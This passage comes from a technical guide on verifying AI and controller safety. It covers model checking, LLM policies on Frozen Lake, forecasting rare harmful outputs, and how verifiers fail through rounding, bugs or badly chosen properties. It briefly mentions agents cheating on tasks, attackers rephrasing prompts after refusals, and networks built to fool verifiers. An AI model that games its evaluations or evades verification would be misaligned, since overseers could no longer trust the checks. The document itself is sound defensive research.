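The values in the last column are far too high because most random vectors never occur in a real run. The margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate and two sampling errors, one for that error rate and one for the final share. If the classifier errs 1% of the time and each sampling error is allowed 2 percentage points, the margin is 5 points. Achieving this at 99.9% confidence takes about 10,400 samples for the error rate and as many again for the final share.

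These margins may be too narrow. In the 16 × 16 task, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its test examples and accepted 12.7% of the random vectors. If it has the same error rate on random vectors, and all its errors are wrong acceptances, then about 13% of the accepted vectors can't occur. The estimate could then be off by much more than 2.61 points. RNN-ProVe also counts all accepted memories equally, although some may occur in most runs and others hardly ever, so its result is not the probability of a forbidden action in operation.

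### How each agent multiplies the states

When several agents share an environment, the state has to describe all of them. If each agent has k possible positions and m possible memory states, N agents have (k × m)^N joint combinations. The table shows the number of combinations for a 10 × 10 grid with three memory states per agent, and the time to check them all once at a million states per second.

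| Agents | Joint positions | Positions and memories | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | Under 1 millisecond |
| 2 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 27 million | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 8.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| 5 | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10^12 | 28 days |
| 6 | 10^12 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 23 years |

The number of joint actions also multiplies with each added agent. Six agents with four actions each have 4,096 joint actions in every state of the MDP. Fixing the agents' policies removes the choice among these actions, but the joint states remain.

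Marzari and Marchesini check each agent separately instead of checking the joint states, and report the worst result. When two robots had to push a box together on a 20 × 20 grid, the worse robot failed to push in 1.73% of the accepted memories. Checking N agents separately takes only N times as long as checking one, but it can miss failures that arise between agents. For example, two robots may each obey the rule "never drive into a wall or a stationary robot" and still collide when both enter a narrow doorway at once. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks are enough to guarantee a team's safety.

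A sound alternative is to check each agent against everything the others could do, as with an opponent in a game. The check may then fail because of behaviour that the other agents' policies never produce.

### Enumerating the answers of a language model

A language model reads and writes text in **tokens**, which are words or parts of words. Its output can depend on all the text it has received so far, so that text is its memory. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible texts of n tokens. If V is 100,000, there are 10^15 texts of three tokens and 10^500 texts of 100 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10^100 texts of 100 tokens.

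In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, published in October 2025, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb avoided this growth by building every prompt from a small state. One of their tasks was *Frozen Lake*, in which an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes to reach a frisbee. The intended move succeeds one time in three, and otherwise the agent slides sideways. They extended COOL-MC so that a language model picks the action in each position:

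1. Insert the current position into a fixed prompt that explains the grid and asks for the name of one move.
2. Run the language model with a fixed random seed, so that the same prompt always produces the same answer.
3. Convert the answer into an action with a parser, which substitutes a default if the answer is invalid.

The enumeration then continues as with any other policy, and Storm computes the probability of falling into the water.

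They tested five open models that run on an ordinary computer and compared them with networks trained for each task. The other two tasks were driving a taxi without running out of fuel and trading stocks without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure in each task.

| Policy | Taxi | Stock trading | *Frozen Lake* | States, *Frozen Lake* | Time, *Frozen Lake* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
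| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | No result in 5 hours | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n, e4b version | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 17 | 3 s |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| Trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 14 | Under 1 s |

An agent that picked every move on *Frozen Lake* at random would fall into a hole with probability 0.986, so four of the language models did little better than chance.

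Mistral's result is zero because the agent never leaves the top row. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which under the rules of the grid can only come from answering "up" every time. The agent starts in the top row, where the edge blocks that move, so it slides left and right along the row forever. Mistral therefore satisfies the safety property, but a check of the probability of reaching the frisbee would have given 0. The trained network's 18% is about the lowest risk possible for a policy that doesn't stay on the ice forever.

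The parser can also affect the result. In the taxi task, DeepSeek's model reached only six states and gave two invalid answers, which the parser replaced with the default. The model's perfect score may be partly due to that default.

DeepSeek's model took more than four hours for 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state, probably because it writes out long reasoning before each answer. At that speed, the blood bank's 5,209 states would take 54 days.

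These models were small even for 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The procedure would also work with a stronger model, because it needs only the model's answers. The check was feasible because the prompt depended only on the position, which is a single number. If the prompt also listed the earlier positions, with up to three outcomes per move, there could be 3.5 billion histories after 20 moves. The result applies only to this combination of model, prompt, parser and seed, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs its own check.

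### When the input is open text

An assistant that reads emails, web pages and code can receive too many different prompts to list. Testers usually write a set of scenarios and run the model many times in each, for example to measure how often an agent cheats on its tasks.

Enough runs can make such a rate precise for the chosen scenarios, but the rate may be quite different in others. Suppose testers drew 25 scenarios at random from all those an agent will encounter, and the agent didn't cheat in any of them. At 95% confidence, up to 11% of all scenarios could still lead it to cheat. To lower that figure, the testers would need more scenarios rather than more runs of the same 25.

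**Extrapolating from a smaller test.** By the 3/n rule, 1,000 harmless answers show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is little help if the model will answer a million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring the probability of a harmful answer, even if that answer never appears. The probability of one specific sentence can be calculated directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token.

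They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

and it estimates the constants C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries produces the harmful answer with probability 10^-4 and the tenth riskiest with probability 10^-6. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks the exponent by a third. The forecast for the riskiest query is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

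Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

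Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast for a single query can also understate the overall risk, because small probabilities add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. The method can also forecast this combined risk. With 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

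All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who change their prompts after each refusal break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test such cases. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six.

**Estimating one rare output.** Wu and Hilton (2024) worked on the even narrower problem of estimating how often a small language model outputs one particular token when a program draws the prompts from a precisely defined distribution. The model always outputs the token with the highest score. They compared importance sampling, using prompts chosen to make the token more likely, with extrapolation from the scores.

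As an example of the second approach, suppose that on random prompts the token's score is 10 below the highest score on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If this shortfall follows a bell curve, it drops below zero with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A few thousand prompts are enough to estimate the average and standard deviation, whereas observing the token directly would take millions. But the result depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the standard deviation were 2.5 instead of 2, the probability would be 110 times as high.

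Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. They work because a single score measures how close the model came to the rare output. Cheating on a task can take an agent hundreds of steps, and no single token identifies it, so a tester would need a similar score for how close each run came to cheating before using either approach.

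## How a completed check can still be wrong

Errors in a completed check are harder to notice than a check that runs out of time or memory. The model may not match the real task, the controller in use may differ from the one checked, the arithmetic or the software may be faulty, or the property may not express what people wanted. Researchers have counted arithmetic errors on standard benchmarks, but most of the other errors seem to have been reported only in individual cases.

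### A model that leaves things out

In the blood bank's model, Gross cut off daily demand at 20 units and scaled up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Demand is highest on Wednesdays, averaging eight units. Under the full distribution, demand would exceed 20 units on about one Wednesday in 10,600, but in the model it never does.

The cut-off hardly matters for the trained policy. The chance of at least one day with demand above 20 is about 0.15% over 100 days, so the stockout risk of 2.9% can be off by at most about 0.15 percentage points. But Gross also gives a risk of 3 × 10^-10 for the best possible policy, and the chance of demand above 20 on at least one of the 14 Sundays in that period is about 7 × 10^-10. The model therefore leaves out events more likely than the risk it is meant to measure, so we can learn little about a real blood bank from the 3 × 10^-10 figure.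 The bank could find the problem in its own records, since a single day with demand for 21 units would contradict the model.

Small errors in the model can add up over a long run. If the model assigns a share η of the probability to the wrong next states in every state, a probability over T steps can be off by as much as T × η. For example, an error of 0.1% per step could change a result over 200 steps by up to 20 percentage points.

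Repeating the check with other values shows how much an uncertain number matters. On the slippery floor, the robot's risk is the cube of the slip probability, so the risk stays below 1% as long as the robot slips less than 21.5% of the time. An engineer who estimated a slip probability of 10% from a few dozen trials can probably rely on that result. Each additional value requires another run of the model checker.

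A check can also miss a near-collision that happens between time steps. Besides assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, Bak and Tran checked for near-collisions only once per second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets of states would cover the motion between checks.

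The training environment may also differ from the model being checked. COOL-MC can train a policy in one program and check it against a separately written model, and Gross and colleagues state that the tool assumes no formal relation between the two. An engineer can compare them by feeding the same states and actions to both.

### A different controller in operation

A proof about a controller that rounds its inputs doesn't apply if the code in the aircraft leaves out the rounding. The hardware can also make the controller in the aircraft differ from the one in the proof, in ways that are harder to notice.

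Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the network processes together.

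Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks to behave differently depending on how they are run. One of them recognised 98% of handwritten digits when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.1% when the same processor handled them one by one. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and each missed the hidden behaviour in at least two networks. The verifiers compute bounds for an ideal network with exact arithmetic, which differs slightly from the deployed network.

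An ordinary network contains no such trap, so these results don't show how often honest deployments go wrong. They matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier of a policy.

Rounding can change an ordinary policy's action only where two actions have almost the same score. A program that enumerates the states can record the gap between the two highest scores in each state. Where the gap is tiny, the checker can allow both actions and use Storm to compute the worst case. COOL-MC supports policies with several permitted actions, and Gross and colleagues used them for a taxi whose fuel gauge can't distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. This takes little extra computation if near ties are rare, but the model may grow toward the full MDP if there are many.

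Another option is to fix the processor, library, precision and batch size, and run the check on the same setup. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if the verifier follows its exact order of operations and its rounding rules. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier would have to find the worst order, a problem they suspect is NP-hard.

The language-model check in the previous section used a fixed random seed, so it doesn't cover a deployed model that draws its answers at random. Even with a fixed seed, answers might vary if the server processes several requests together and the batch size changes. An engineer can test for this by repeating a prompt. By the 3/n rule, if 300 answers are identical, the probability of a different answer is at most about 1%. But if every step had that 1% chance, a run of 200 steps would have an 87% chance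 of including at least one unchecked action. It would be safer to check such a model as a policy that chooses at random.

### Arithmetic that stops too soon

Value iteration, Storm's usual method for large chains, stops once the values barely change, but they may still be far from the right answer.

Suppose that at each step a machine fails with probability q, shuts down safely with probability q, and otherwise keeps running. By symmetry, it eventually fails with probability 0.5. A program that estimates this probability by repeated updates, starting from 0, gets q on its first pass. If q is 5 × 10^-7 and the program stops once the estimate changes by less than 10^-6, it stops after that pass and reports a risk of 5 × 10^-7 instead of 0.5.

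Model checkers have made errors of this kind. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier, Klein and colleagues, describes a 41-state model in which the correct probability is 0.5. PRISM returned 0.1943, and MRMC returned 0.

That model came from earlier work on this weakness, so Baier and colleagues also ran PRISM on 294 standard benchmark problems. It missed the requested precision of 10^-6 in 67 of them, but the error was never more than 0.01. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) also notes that ordinary value iteration is accurate enough on most case studies. Large errors still occur in practice, as when value iteration gave 0.33 instead of 0.69 on an error-handler model that was not designed to cause trouble.

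**Interval iteration** corrects this by running a second calculation that starts from 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two, so the program can stop when they are close enough. For the machine above, the bounds after one pass are 0.0000005 and 0.9999995, which are clearly too far apart to stop. Bringing them within 10^-6 of each other takes about 14 million passes. The extra computation is usually modest, although in one of Baier and colleagues' benchmarks the number of passes rose from 5 to 159. *Optimistic Value Iteration* instead guesses an upper bound after an ordinary run and tests whether it is valid. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) offers a third method with guaranteed bounds.

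The problem still affects current tools if the user picks the ordinary method. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested a task in which each step forward has a 50% chance of sending the system back to the start. With a chain of 20 steps, Storm and the model checker mcsta gave 0.247 for the lowest probability of success and 0.5 for the highest. The correct values are 1/3 and 2/3.

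Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but they also failed on long chains when the software used ordinary rounded numbers. Policy iteration was correct for chains of up to 20 steps. For the nine linear programming solvers, the limit ranged from 18 to 34 steps. Calculating with exact fractions gave the right answer but took longer.

This error is a concern when the property has no time limit and the system can run for a very long time or keep losing its progress. It does not affect the blood bank's 2.9%, because a limit of 200 steps requires exactly 200 passes.

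Rounding also affects programs that verify networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used a verifier that checks whether small changes to an image can alter a network's answer. They adjusted the brightness of 64 images until the verifier only just declared each one safe, then searched for changes that would alter the answer because of rounding. They tried five ways of computing the same network and found such changes in 82 of 320 cases. They found them for 32 of the 64 images with the method that had the largest rounding errors, and for eight with the method that had the fewest failures.

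These rates apply to images at the edge of what the verifier accepts, so ordinary images should fail much less often. The warning sign is a safety margin close to zero. The search overcame margins of up to 0.00032, so requiring a larger one helps if nobody has designed the network to fool the verifier. But Jia and Rinard point out that this guarantees nothing, because a network can be built to magnify small errors. A verifier can get a guarantee by rounding every bound outward, but the bounds must cover the exact method the deployed network uses to calculate its outputs.

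### Bugs in the verifier

Several tools gave wrong answers in the 2026 neural network verification competition (see the section on grids). An "unsafe" answer comes with an input that anyone can run to check it, but a wrong "safe" answer is discovered only if someone else finds a violation, so competitions may miss some of these errors. Running a second tool helps, but it can double the work, and both tools may rely on the same faulty library.

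A model checker can instead supply evidence that a much simpler program can check. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, do this for probabilities of failure. Suppose the model checker claims that the probability of failing from state s is at most x(s). As with a supermartingale, the claim is correct for a Markov chain if x is 1 in every bad state and every other state satisfies

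x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, s') × x(s'), summed over all successors s'.

In the four-state task from the section on enumeration, the values were 0.14 for state 0 and 0.2 for state 1. State 0 passes the test because 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If a bug had produced 0.10 for state 0, the test would fail. The checking program makes one pass through the states and doesn't have to solve any equations.

A lower bound uses the opposite inequality, but that alone is not enough, because a state that leads only to itself would satisfy the inequality with any value. The evidence must therefore also include, for each state with a positive value, a number of steps within which the system can reach a bad state.

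Chatterjee and colleagues proved these conditions correct with a proof assistant, which also generated the checking program. Their version of Storm produced valid evidence for 396 benchmark problems, about nine in ten. Producing this evidence made the exact method up to about twice as slow and interval iteration up to about four times as slow. The separate check usually took less than 30 seconds for a million states, but with more than ten million states, producing the evidence usually took longer than the 15-minute limit. The evidence also helped the researchers find bugs in their own code.

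*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model-checking program is correct, including its rounding. The program is about as fast as existing tools.

Neither proof covers the program that builds the chain from the task description and the policy. If that program scales an input wrongly, the proofs will be valid for the wrong chain. An engineer can write a second program and compare the transitions that the two programs produce for 3,000 randomly chosen states. If they all match, at most about 0.1% of the states are wrong, with 95% confidence. The engineer should compare the most frequently visited states separately, since an error in one of them could invalidate the result.

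### A property that misses the point

An agent that never moves will pass a check that it never falls into the water, much like the language model that stayed in the top row of *Frozen Lake*. To rule out such a policy, Gross and colleagues checked both that their taxi never runs out of fuel and that it completes two jobs. A parked taxi would pass the first check but fail the second. The second check took less than five seconds.

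Another common problem is that the property measures a substitute for the outcome of interest. In the platelet study, Gross used a full store as a sign of potential waste and found a 1.1% probability that the store would fill up within 200 steps. But platelets are wasted when they expire, which can happen when the store is far from full. If a store with room for 30 units holds ten, all on their last day, and patients need four, the bank throws away six. The model already includes a formula for the expected number of expired units, so Storm could calculate expected waste directly.

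An average can also hide the failures that matter most. Developers often judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well by this measure and still cause new collisions. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near-collision without the system and 50 with it. That is a 95% reduction, but 20 of the 50 could be encounters that were safe until the system advised a turn. A separate property should cover encounters that would be safe without any advice.

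A quick test is to check the same properties on policies whose correct result is obvious, such as one that does nothing and one that heads straight for an unsafe state. If the idle policy passes everything, a property about completing the task is missing. If the dangerous policy passes, the labels on the unsafe states are probably wrong.

### What a coverage claim should state

In an invented example, a cart carries boxes across a warehouse floor of 20 × 20 cells while a forklift drives back and forth along an aisle of 20 cells. The state consists of the cart's column and row, the forklift's position and direction, and the battery charge in 51 levels, which gives 816,000 combinations. An engineer watched the forklift make 10,000 moves, and it reversed direction in 10% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true reversal rate is between 8.6% and 11.4%, with 95% confidence.

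| Item | Entry for the cart |
|---|---|
| Set of states | All 61,304 states that the cart can reach from the loading dock with a full battery under this policy |
| Model | Forklift moves one cell per step and reverses 10% of the time (range 8.6% to 11.4%); dry floor; perfect sensors |
| Controller | Version 12 of the network, always taking its highest-scoring action, on the cart's own processor with a batch size of 1; no near ties |
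| Properties | Collision within 500 steps; delivery within 500 steps |
| Exact result for a 10% reversal rate | Collision 0.21%; delivery 99.1% |
| Bounds for the whole range of reversal rates | Collision at most 0.34%; delivery at least 98.7% |
| Error and confidence | Rounding error below 10^-9; 95% confidence in the range of reversal rates |
| Tests of the check itself | A second program reproduced the transitions of 3,000 random states; a parked cart failed the delivery property |
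| Left out | People on foot, a second forklift, sensor faults, other starting points, later versions of the network |

The collision risk to quote is the bound of 0.34%, because the exact figure of 0.21% depends on a reversal rate that the engineer only estimated. Watching the forklift for 40,000 moves would halve the range of possible reversal rates and should bring the bound closer to the exact figure. More computing time would not narrow the gap.
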